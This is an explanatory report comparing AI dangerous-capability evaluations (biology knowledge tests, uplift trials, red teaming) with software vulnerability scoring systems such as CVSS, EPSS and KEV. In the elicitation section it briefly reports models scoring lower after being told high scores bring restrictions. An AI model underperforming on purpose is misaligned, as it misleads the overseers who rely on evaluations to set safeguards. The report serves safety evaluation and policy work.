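# Severity, Exploitability and Usable Uplift in Evaluating Dangerous AI Capabilities

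## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and what is disputed?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or carry out serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new model and use the results to help decide which safeguards it needs. Some are knowledge tests, which score a model's answers to questions about a dangerous subject. Others are functional tests, which score whether a person using the model, or the model working alone, completed a task.

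In biology, testing a model's knowledge and testing how much it helps beginners can give very different results. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks questions, written by virology experts, about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of experts at this kind of troubleshooting. In the summer of 2025, 77 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had access to o3 and other leading models, while 76 others had only the ordinary internet. Both groups spent eight weeks attempting the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with the models completed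 the core steps, compared with five people without them.

### From a test score to a safety decision

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the safety document it published with the model, though it built some of the virology tasks with outside firms and brought in specialists to probe the model. Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models on the steps they would need to copy themselves onto new computers. Independent groups such as Active Site, which ran the Cambridge trial, do some of the slower work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

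Evaluation results matter because developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind links test results to these thresholds. The company first works out how someone could plausibly cause severe harm with a model. It then sets the threshold at the level of ability that makes this possible, chooses tasks that stand in for that ability, and ties the threshold to a score on those tasks. If the model falls short of the score, the company can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. If the model reaches the score, the company adds safeguards and testers try to break them.

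The connection between thresholds and scores is weak because companies tend to define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people. The model must not significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) infers from these policies that a study's users must be non-experts, that the model's assistance must make it possible to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and that the improvement must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A multiple-choice score can't show any of this directly, so companies have to infer what a person could do from what the model answers, and this inference is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they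 could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

### From the exam paper to the laboratory

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest kind to run and the furthest from actual harm. Software can mark them, so a developer can put a model through many of them within days. The VCT has 279 questions, and for each one the test-taker must pick out every true statement from a list. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one new model's results on the text-only questions, accordingly describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues warn that models sometimes find the right option by a shortcut, which inflates the score.

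Open questions don't list options, so the model has to produce its own answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a related OpenAI test that uses 21 experimental results the company collected from seven academics. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have already seen the answers. The model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis.

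Agent tasks come a step closer. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps without a person directing each one. Testers score what it produces, such as a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen or a break-in on a practice computer. In a simulated laboratory that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. These tasks are harder to mark. In one Anthropic test, models design DNA fragments to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would never yield a functioning virus.

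In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and then judge how much the model helped. Anthropic's experts rate the help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that a world-leading expert might offer). They rate the feasibility of the resulting plan separately, so a model can be rated very helpful even if the plan would fail. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for help. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Because the ratings varied so much, a different panel could easily have reached a different verdict.

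Controlled trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare their results, come closest to measuring usable uplift. Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, with reporting one. The trials also vary considerably in how close they come. In Anthropic's, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which the consultancy Deloitte graded, whereas the Cambridge participants had to hand in living cells and working DNA.

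Few models go through every stage of testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may begin by comparing a new model's scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests the skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique. It might simulate a long stretch of an attack, with and without the model's help, only after those tests.

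### What a claim of uplift leaves open

The result of a trial depends heavily on choices that researchers make before it starts. The first is the threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps, such as a biology undergraduate working alone to make a known pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains why the choice of actor matters. Someone working alone gains information and help with troubleshooting but is still limited by poor laboratory skills, whereas an organised group can pool its skills and equipment and do more with the same information. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it is already highly capable, but even a small gain could matter more there.

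The baseline is what the same actor could accomplish with the other tools and information available at the time. In the Cambridge trial, it was search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia and read-only forums, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. This makes the comparison clean but increasingly artificial, because anyone planning harm in late 2026 can already use older models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison have AI help.

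Uplift is how much access to a model improves a stated actor's performance over the baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. Organizations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts the definition in a RAND paper, which includes any gain in human performance, with the UK institute's narrower focus on bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for differences between successive versions of a model, which involve no human participants.

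Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic's red teamers generally used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards and gave it web search and research tools. Without elicitation, a model can look safer than it is because it refuses questions that a determined attacker would get it to answer. Some models have also scored lower than usual in experiments after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Ordinary users can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often beat the novices using them.

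Help is usable if a specified actor, with specified resources, can turn it into progress on the harmful task itself. For example, correct instructions for growing human cells are usable by a beginner who has an incubator and can tell when the cells are dying, but are of little use to a beginner with neither the equipment nor that skill.

### Knowing and doing

People who think knowledge scores overstate the danger can point to the Cambridge trial, and Hong and colleagues offer an explanation that supports them. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know enough to ask such a question, notice a wrong answer or work out what to ask next. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Anthropic's red teamers saw a similar problem with a much newer model. Users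 who knew how to challenge it caught its mistakes, while the others carried them forward. Exam questions also leave out practical obstacles, such as obtaining restricted materials or access to a specialised facility.

The other side holds that functional tests are slow, limited and liable to detect dangers late. The same trial supports their argument, because its results are weak grounds for reassurance, even about the models of 2025. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

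It is weaker still for later ones. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them. A 2026 model got both right. So bad advice caused at least some of what looked like a lack of practical skill, and the advice has since improved. It would take another trial to find out whether beginners would now finish the work.

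In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people lacking tacit knowledge, the know-how usually gained only by doing the work, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the VCT, so they have some stake in the value of knowledge tests. That stake does not affect the argument, which depends on a judgement about which skills the simplest route requires.

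Limited resources and legal restrictions also constrain functional tests. The Frontier Model Forum considers the most realistic trials too resource-intensive to repeat for every model, and Anthropic sometimes skips them for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. Researchers who studied real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so they substitute harmless tasks. A trial can also overstate the danger if it supplies an equipped laboratory, because that removes obstacles a real attacker would face.

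Together, the studies by Hong and by Zhang narrow the disagreement. Both compared novices given models from around mid-2025 with novices who had internet access alone. Zhang and colleagues found a gain large enough for novices with models to beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. But their 57 participants worked only at a computer, producing answers, code and designs. Models of that generation clearly improved what beginners could do at a computer, but it is much less certain how much of the improvement would have carried over to laboratory work.

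A knowledge test that cannot settle whether a model is dangerous can still serve as an early warning. It is quick enough to run on every model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test. But the warning is no longer useful once every new model triggers it. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it matches the expert average of 0.221, and its three latest models in the Mythos 5.1 comparison scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59.

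*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring each stage separately, from finding information through planning and troubleshooting to physical work and recovery from failure. Software security has long measured the severity of a flaw separately from the likelihood of its exploitation. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will be seen exploiting the flaw within 30 days. An AI evaluation could likewise report the harm a misuse would do and its probability separately, rather than inferring both from a single virology score.

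## How do security scores separate severity from exploitability, and has it helped?

Security teams have far more flaws than they have time to fix. Each publicly reported flaw gets a number in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which had more than 318,000 entries by June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. *The EPSS Model*, from the US non-profit FIRST, cites research that found most organisations fix 10 to 15% of their open flaws in a month. FIRST publishes both CVSS and EPSS, which teams use mainly to choose which flaws to fix first.

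CVSS and EPSS don't correspond neatly to severity and exploitability, because people tend to merge four different quantities. The first is ease of attack, a property of the flaw itself, such as whether someone can reach it from the internet or needs a password first. CVSS counts this as part of severity. The second is whether an exploit exists, which can change overnight when somebody publishes code. CVSS has an optional entry for it. The third is the probability of exploitation, which EPSS estimates. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls EPSS "a measure of exploitability", although it forecasts what attackers will do, not how hard the attack is. The fourth is recorded exploitation, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in its KEV catalogue.

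A flaw can be high on one of these and low on the rest. A bug in an obscure router may take a single web request to exploit but never attract an attacker, while criminals may work hard to exploit a difficult bug in a popular firewall.

### How CVSS mixes harm with ease of attack

In CVSS version 3.1, an analyst works out a base score by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something such as open a file. Three describe the harm as a loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes it) or availability (the system stops working). The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines the base score as the severity that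 follows from the flaw's constant characteristics, assuming a reasonable worst case.

Each value has a numerical weight. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the ease-of-attack part as:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network with no special preparation, no account and no help from a victim. The four weights are then 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and exploitability comes to 3.9. If the attacker can also read everything on the system, change it, and shut the system down, each of these three total losses has a weight of 0.56. The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, which is about 0.915, and multiplies that by 6.42 to give an impact of 5.9. Before rounding, the two parts add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to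 9.8 out of 10. That is in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0.

If the harm stays the same but the attacker needs physical access to the machine, the weight for attack vector drops from 0.85 to 0.2, exploitability falls to 0.9, and the score falls to 6.8, which is only "medium". A network flaw that only lets an attacker knock a service offline scores 7.5, higher than a flaw that gives full control of the machine to anyone with physical access. So CVSS does not measure harm alone, even though nearly everyone calls it a severity score.

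FIRST considers a flaw more severe if it can be attacked over the internet than if it requires physical access to the machine, because more people can attack it. But that reason concerns how likely an attack is, and many people read the score as a measure of the damage an attack would do.

The existence of an exploit, by contrast, hardly affects a version 3.1 score. Analysts can multiply the base score by a factor for the maturity of exploit code, and the lowest factor, for "unproven", is 0.91. The example then comes to 8.92, which rounds up to 9.0, so the flaw is still rated critical even if nobody has shown that an attack on it works.

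### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* (CVSS) in November 2023, partly to discourage people from treating the base score as the whole of CVSS. It added labels that show what went into a score. CVSS-B means base metrics only, and CVSS-BTE means that someone has added information about threats and the environment where the software runs. Analysts now rate harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems separately, instead of using the Scope metric. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that an attacker does not fully control, such as having to win a race between two processes. FIRST also dropped two of the three metrics that change over time and renamed the third Exploit Maturity.

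FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for the new version, gives Exploit Maturity three values:

- Unreported: nobody knows of any public proof-of-concept code, attack attempts or tools that simplify an attack.
- Proof-of-Concept: code is public, but there are still no known attempts or simplifying tools.
- Attacked: someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a tool that simplifies attacks is available, publicly or privately.

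The last value therefore still combines two quantities, because a flaw under active attack gets the same rating as one for which someone has only built a convenient tool.

Exploit Maturity affects the score more than the old multiplier did. In version 4.0, the network flaw in the example scores 9.3 if the value is Attacked and 8.1 if it is Unreported, which takes it out of the critical band. FIRST leaves it to the organisations that use the software to fill in the value, and treats a blank as Attacked. According to its own site, the National Vulnerability Database, where many people look up scores, did not supply the value in 2024. A base-only score in version 4.0 is therefore calculated as if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This is cautious, but it loses the information that would separate the few flaws under attack from the many that are not.

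Version 4.0 also replaced the formula. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets of comparable severity and asked experts to compare examples from them. It used the answers to rank the sets, then fitted the ranking to the 0 to 10 scale so that the boundaries between bands stayed roughly where they had been. The calculator now looks up the score for a flaw's set and adjusts it slightly for the flaw's position within the set. Because the scores are based on a ranking, a flaw that scores 9 is not necessarily three times as severe as one that scores 3, and a team cannot add up the scores of several flaws to find out how exposed a server is.

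### A working exploit is more than a proof of concept

Proof-of-concept code may only crash a program. The crash shows that the flaw is real, but turning it into control of the machine can take much more work, and sometimes nobody succeeds. *Expected Exploitability* (2022), by Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, presents a metric that estimates how likely someone is to develop a functional exploit. The estimate is updated as people publish technical write-ups and proof-of-concept code. The metric uses a proof of concept as evidence of how close a functional exploit is, but does not count it as one.

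In a test on 103,137 vulnerabilities, the metric's precision (the share of flagged flaws that got a functional exploit) was 86%, compared with 49% for existing metrics. Its estimates improved after disclosure as more material appeared. The technical features available on the day of disclosure, which are largely those used to calculate a CVSS base score, predicted exploit development poorly.

The hardest part was knowing which flaws had no exploit. Someone may have written one and kept it private, and evidence of exploits surfaces more readily for some kinds of flaw than for others. A model trained on such data can learn where people look for exploits instead of where exploits exist. Suciu and colleagues developed training methods to limit this effect, but the methods cannot reveal undisclosed exploits. Expected Exploitability also covers only whether exploit code will exist, while EPSS estimates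 whether anyone will use it.

### How EPSS forecasts exploitation

The people who build EPSS record the days on which attackers tried to exploit each flaw, using data from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers), network traffic sensors, and detection software on individual computers. These records provide the training labels, the outcomes that the model learns to predict.

The inputs include each flaw's type, its vendor and product, what an attacker needs to use it, how much people are discussing it, and whether exploit code is available. The availability of exploit code becomes a weaker signal if attackers can have AI models write exploits in private. The builders track dates closely because they want to compare activity before and after someone adds a flaw to Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. A listing in KEV is also an input. Defenders may rush to patch a listed flaw,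 which makes it less attractive to attackers, but the listing could also draw attackers' attention to it.

XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, finds the patterns that link the inputs to the attempts. To test a model, the builders train it on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then check its predictions against the most recent two months.

Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that sensors will record exploitation activity for each published CVE in the next 30 days. It also gives each CVE a percentile rank against all the others. Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can combine them, which it can't do with CVSS scores. If a server has 50 flaws with a score of 0.02 each, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one sees exploitation activity somewhere is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

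Version 1 of EPSS used 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, and version 2 used more than 1,000, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues reported that version 3 was 82% better than earlier models at distinguishing exploited flaws from the rest. The current model, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. It scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. Empirical Security attributes the improvement to changes including better detection of published exploit code and better calibration, which means that about 10% of flaws with a score of 0.1 should be exploited.

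### Does a high score predict exploitation?

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci tested whether high CVSS scores were associated with exploitation. They used the same design that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people who do not, and check whether the suspected cause had been more common in the first group. Here the cases were flaws that attackers had exploited, and the suspected cause was a high CVSS score.

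"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was equivalent to picking flaws at random. The existence of a proof of concept was a significantly better guide, and fixing flaws with exploits for sale on black markets reduced risk the most. Knowing what attackers had available was more useful than knowing how bad or how easy an attack would be in principle.

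The scoring systems can be compared on two measures, coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects for fixing. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers exploit. A rule to fix every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. FIRST compared two rules on the 139,473 flaws that had a CVSS version 3 score on 1 October 2023, of which 3,852 had exploitation activity in the following 30 days.

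| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, exploited | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or above | 80,024 (57.4% of all) | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 0.1 or above | 3,735 (2.7% of all) | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Picking flaws at random would have given an efficiency of about 2.8%, so the CVSS rule did only a little better than chance. Older data gave similar results. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put the same rule's efficiency at 5 to 7% and its coverage at 45 to 65%.

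The EPSS rule missed 1,417 exploited flaws, about twice as many as the CVSS rule. A team that could fix 80,000 flaws would therefore have been safer following CVSS, but hardly any team can fix that many. A team with time to fix 10% of all the flaws, picking at random among those scoring 7.0 or above, would have reached only about 14% of the exploited ones. A fairer comparison holds coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule flags, constant. When the EPSS developers did this for version 2, at a coverage of about half, a CVSS rule flagged 253 of every 1,000 flaws and EPSS flagged 47.

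FIRST does not recommend a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 lowers coverage to around 45% and raises efficiency to around 85%, which might suit a small team with no time for wasted work. An organisation with more staff and more to lose might act on anything that scores above 0.01.

The comparison somewhat favors EPSS, because it is trained to predict exploitation, which is the outcome that coverage and efficiency measure. CVSS is meant to measure severity, and FIRST tells users to combine the base score with information about threats and their own systems. The results are mainly evidence against patching everything that scores above 7.0. None of these studies tested whether CVSS ranks harm correctly.

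### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS does not measure what an attack would do to a particular organisation. A flaw with a score of 0.01 on a hospital's medication system may deserve attention before one with a score of 0.6 on a spare test machine. FIRST accepts this and describes EPSS as a measure of threat, which a team has to combine with its own knowledge of impact and existing defences. That is reasonable as long as teams do so, but it means that teams cannot identify the most dangerous flaw from EPSS alone.

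The score also predicts whether a flaw will be exploited anywhere, rather than at a particular organisation. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* summarises a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, which found that fewer than 5% of exploits reached more than one in ten organisations. An accurate score can therefore still be a poor guide to whether attackers will exploit the flaw at a given company.

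Another objection is that EPSS counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. A sensor may record an attack on a honeypot, or on a machine that does not run the vulnerable software. Counting attempts makes sense for forecasting attackers' behaviour, since an attempt shows interest and its success depends largely on the target's defences. But it makes the score much less useful for estimating losses. If criminals try to exploit a flaw on millions of machines but nearly everyone has patched it, the flaw could have a high score and cause little damage.

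The dependence on sensors is more troubling. FIRST says that for any flaw, either someone has seen it exploited or nobody knows whether it has been. An intruder who uses a flaw carefully against three targets may never trip a sensor. The model is then trained on a label that wrongly marks the flaw as unexploited. The same gap distorts the test of the model, because the 63.2% coverage figure counts only exploitation that sensors saw. If unseen attacks tend to involve different kinds of flaw, the true coverage could be lower without the test revealing it.

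FIRST leaves recent exploitation out of the inputs to the daily EPSS score because a model that had this information would learn to give very low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack. The model instead scores a flaw by its similarity to flaws that attackers have exploited before. The exclusion also has a commercial purpose, since some of the data comes from companies that sell it, and a score that jumped whenever they saw an attack would give that data away for free. As a result, a flaw can have a low EPSS score while attackers are using it. FIRST tells users to ignore the score in that case and act on the evidence of exploitation.

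Outsiders also have trouble checking the model. CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, criticised version 2 for an opaque process and for relying on donated data that might not continue. FIRST says in its FAQ that it does not share the data, model or code, and that commercial partners asked it to keep the data private. Outsiders can still compare the published scores with later attacks if they have their own attack data.

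### What counts as known exploitation

CISA created the KEV list in 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding order to federal civilian agencies. The list includes a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a threat actor is using an exploit against public or private organisations. Under CISA's criteria, an attempt counts even if it fails or the target is a honeypot, but scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not. The list is much shorter than the record behind EPSS, which contains evidence of around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month, according to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025).

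Records of exploitation can also be wrong. CISA (2023) removed a flaw in the D-Link DIR-816L router from KEV in December 2023 after concluding that there was insufficient evidence to keep it there. Missing a flaw that attackers have used is harder to correct because nobody knows to look for it.

Mell and Spring, researchers at the US standards agency NIST and at CISA, proposed a way to estimate how much KEV misses in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025). EPSS looks ahead 30 days, whereas their metric, LEV, estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw at some point since its publication. It takes the flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period, and combines them:

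LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score at the start of the first period, p₂ the score at the start of the second, and so on. A flaw that has had a score of 0.05 for a year, or about 12 periods, gets a LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², which is 46%. Adding up LEV across all flaws gives an estimate of the number of flaws that attackers have exploited, which CISA could compare with the number on its list. A team could also use LEV to find old flaws that never had a high score but could have been attacked in any of many months.

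Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound, because EPSS ignores past exploitation and so tends to score previously exploited flaws too low. But the formula also assumes that each period is independent, which can make the estimate too high. Imagine 100 similar flaws, where attackers exploit the same five every month and never exploit the other 95. If EPSS cannot tell them apart, it will correctly give each a score of 0.05 every month. After a year, LEV would estimate a 46% chance that each flaw had been exploited, when only 5% of them had been. Real flaws fall somewhere between this extreme and complete independence. Mell and Spring said that measuring LEV's accuracy would require industry partners with data on actual exploitation.

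### From scores to deadlines

Organisations still have to decide how to act on a probability. In 2019, the Software Engineering Institute's CERT/CC, which had criticised CVSS the year before, worked with CISA to create an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Instead of calculating an overall score, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action. Different kinds of organisation can use different trees.

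The version in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* uses five inputs to choose one of four outcomes. The inputs are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain, whether attackers can automate the attack, how widely essential services depend on the product, and how an attack would affect public well-being. Track and Track* both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved.

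A decision tree keeps its inputs visible, so anyone can trace the answers that led to an action and dispute one of them. By contrast, two flaws can get the same CVSS score, one because it is easy to attack and the other because it would do great harm, and the score alone does not show which is which. However, a decision tree treats two flaws with the same answers identically, even if attackers are far more likely to use one of them. Teams can reduce that problem by feeding an EPSS score into the tree, as CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* demonstrates.

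In June 2026 the US government adopted a tree of this kind to set its own deadlines for fixing flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) orders federal civilian agencies to base the urgency of each fix on four facts: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploitation, and whether a successful exploit gives the attacker partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations.

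| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

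In the top row, where a flaw is not in KEV and the machine is not exposed, the deadline is the same whether an attacker would gain partial or total control. This departs from patching by severity, because potential harm shortens a deadline only when an attack is also practical or already happening. A forensic check, in which the agency looks for signs that an intruder is already inside, applies only to flaws in KEV that give total control.

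CISA's new directive replaces two earlier ones. BOD 19-02 set deadlines by severity, for "critical" and "high" flaws on internet-facing systems, but BOD 22-01, the order that created KEV, had already tied deadlines to recorded exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* was therefore only partly right to present the new directive as the end of an era in which CVSS scores drove priorities. CISA (2026) describes the directive as harmonising and improving the two, and its announcement doesn't mention CVSS or SSVC by name. However, the directive's decision table is SSVC, as CERT/CC's guide to it shows.

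The new approach needs data that is not always available. CISA says it publishes the KEV status, automation and impact answers for every CVE, but VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found SSVC information for only 45.8% of them. Agencies would have to judge the rest themselves. The law firm Wiley points out in its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that attackers may exploit a flaw before CISA adds it to KEV. The table partly allows for this by setting a three-day deadline for exposed flaws that attackers can exploit automatically and that give them total control, even if the flaws are not in KEV. But it does not require the forensic check for these flaws, so an agency could patch one on time and still leave an intruder in place.

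The evidence that any of this has reduced successful attacks is much weaker than the evidence on prediction. FIRST says in its FAQ that it has no formal case studies of organisations using EPSS. The deadlines in BOD 26-04 do not take full effect until 7 December 2026, so there are no results from them yet. Tenable reports that in a CISA trial at one agency, about 1% of the flaws found on the agency's machines fell into the three-day class and more than 60% could wait. That would free a lot of staff time for urgent cases, but it does not show that agencies will use the time well. Tenable also cites a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, even though attackers were known to be using every flaw on the list.

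## How far does the distinction carry over to AI capabilities?

Severity and exploitability are worth separating because they can rank the same flaws very differently. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a comparison of four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five flaws appeared in every system's top 100. AI developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, rather than by severity or exploitability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is only the source of a risk. Measuring it leaves out who would attack, what they would target and how the harm would occur.

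### Matching the quantities

Each quantity that security teams track has a rough counterpart in AI misuse.

| Software security | AI misuse | What could measure the AI quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Impact part of the CVSS score | Harm if the misuse succeeds | Estimates of deaths or losses in a defined scenario |
| Technical write-up of a flaw | Relevant knowledge | Knowledge tests, such as the VCT |
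| Functional exploit | A working product or procedure | Functional tests that check the finished result |
| Ease of attack and exploit maturity | Uplift to a stated actor | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
| EPSS score | Probability of an attempt | Data on attackers and their intentions |
| KEV listing | Recorded misuse | Confirmed incident reports |

A proof of concept falls between the write-up and the functional exploit. Its AI counterpart might be a model that helps a beginner complete one step of a laboratory procedure.

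Functional uplift, the gain that shows up in a functional test, differs from what EPSS measures, though both seem to be about what happens in practice. EPSS forecasts attempts, whether or not they succeed. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, the researchers recruited the participants and gave them the task, so the trial could show how often people who tried succeeded and whether a model changed that, but not how many people would try of their own accord.

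Functional uplift is much closer to the ease-of-attack metrics in CVSS and to exploit maturity. When someone adds an exploit to Metasploit, attackers who could never have written it can use it, and CVSS 4.0 rates a flaw's exploit maturity higher once such a tool exists. A model that walks a beginner through an attack has a similar effect. The match is still loose, because exploitability measures how easy an attack is, while uplift measures how much easier the model makes it. Analysts also score a flaw without specifying an attacker, whereas the same model might help a beginner a great deal and an expert not at all.

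### From uplift to expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that a success would do. They do this with and without the model and take the difference. If the model changes only the chance of success, the calculation simplifies to:

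Added expected harm = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm of a success

An uplift trial can estimate only the middle term of the formula, and only if its participants resemble the people who would make the attempts. The formula also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts or make a successful attack more damaging, and that defenders do not use AI to improve their protection.

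The assumption about attempts is the least certain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. In one scenario, a model enables another 10% of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees to synthesise an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helps attackers plan. The estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% around the second figure. Six experts and five accomplished forecasters reviewed the estimates, and their own median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

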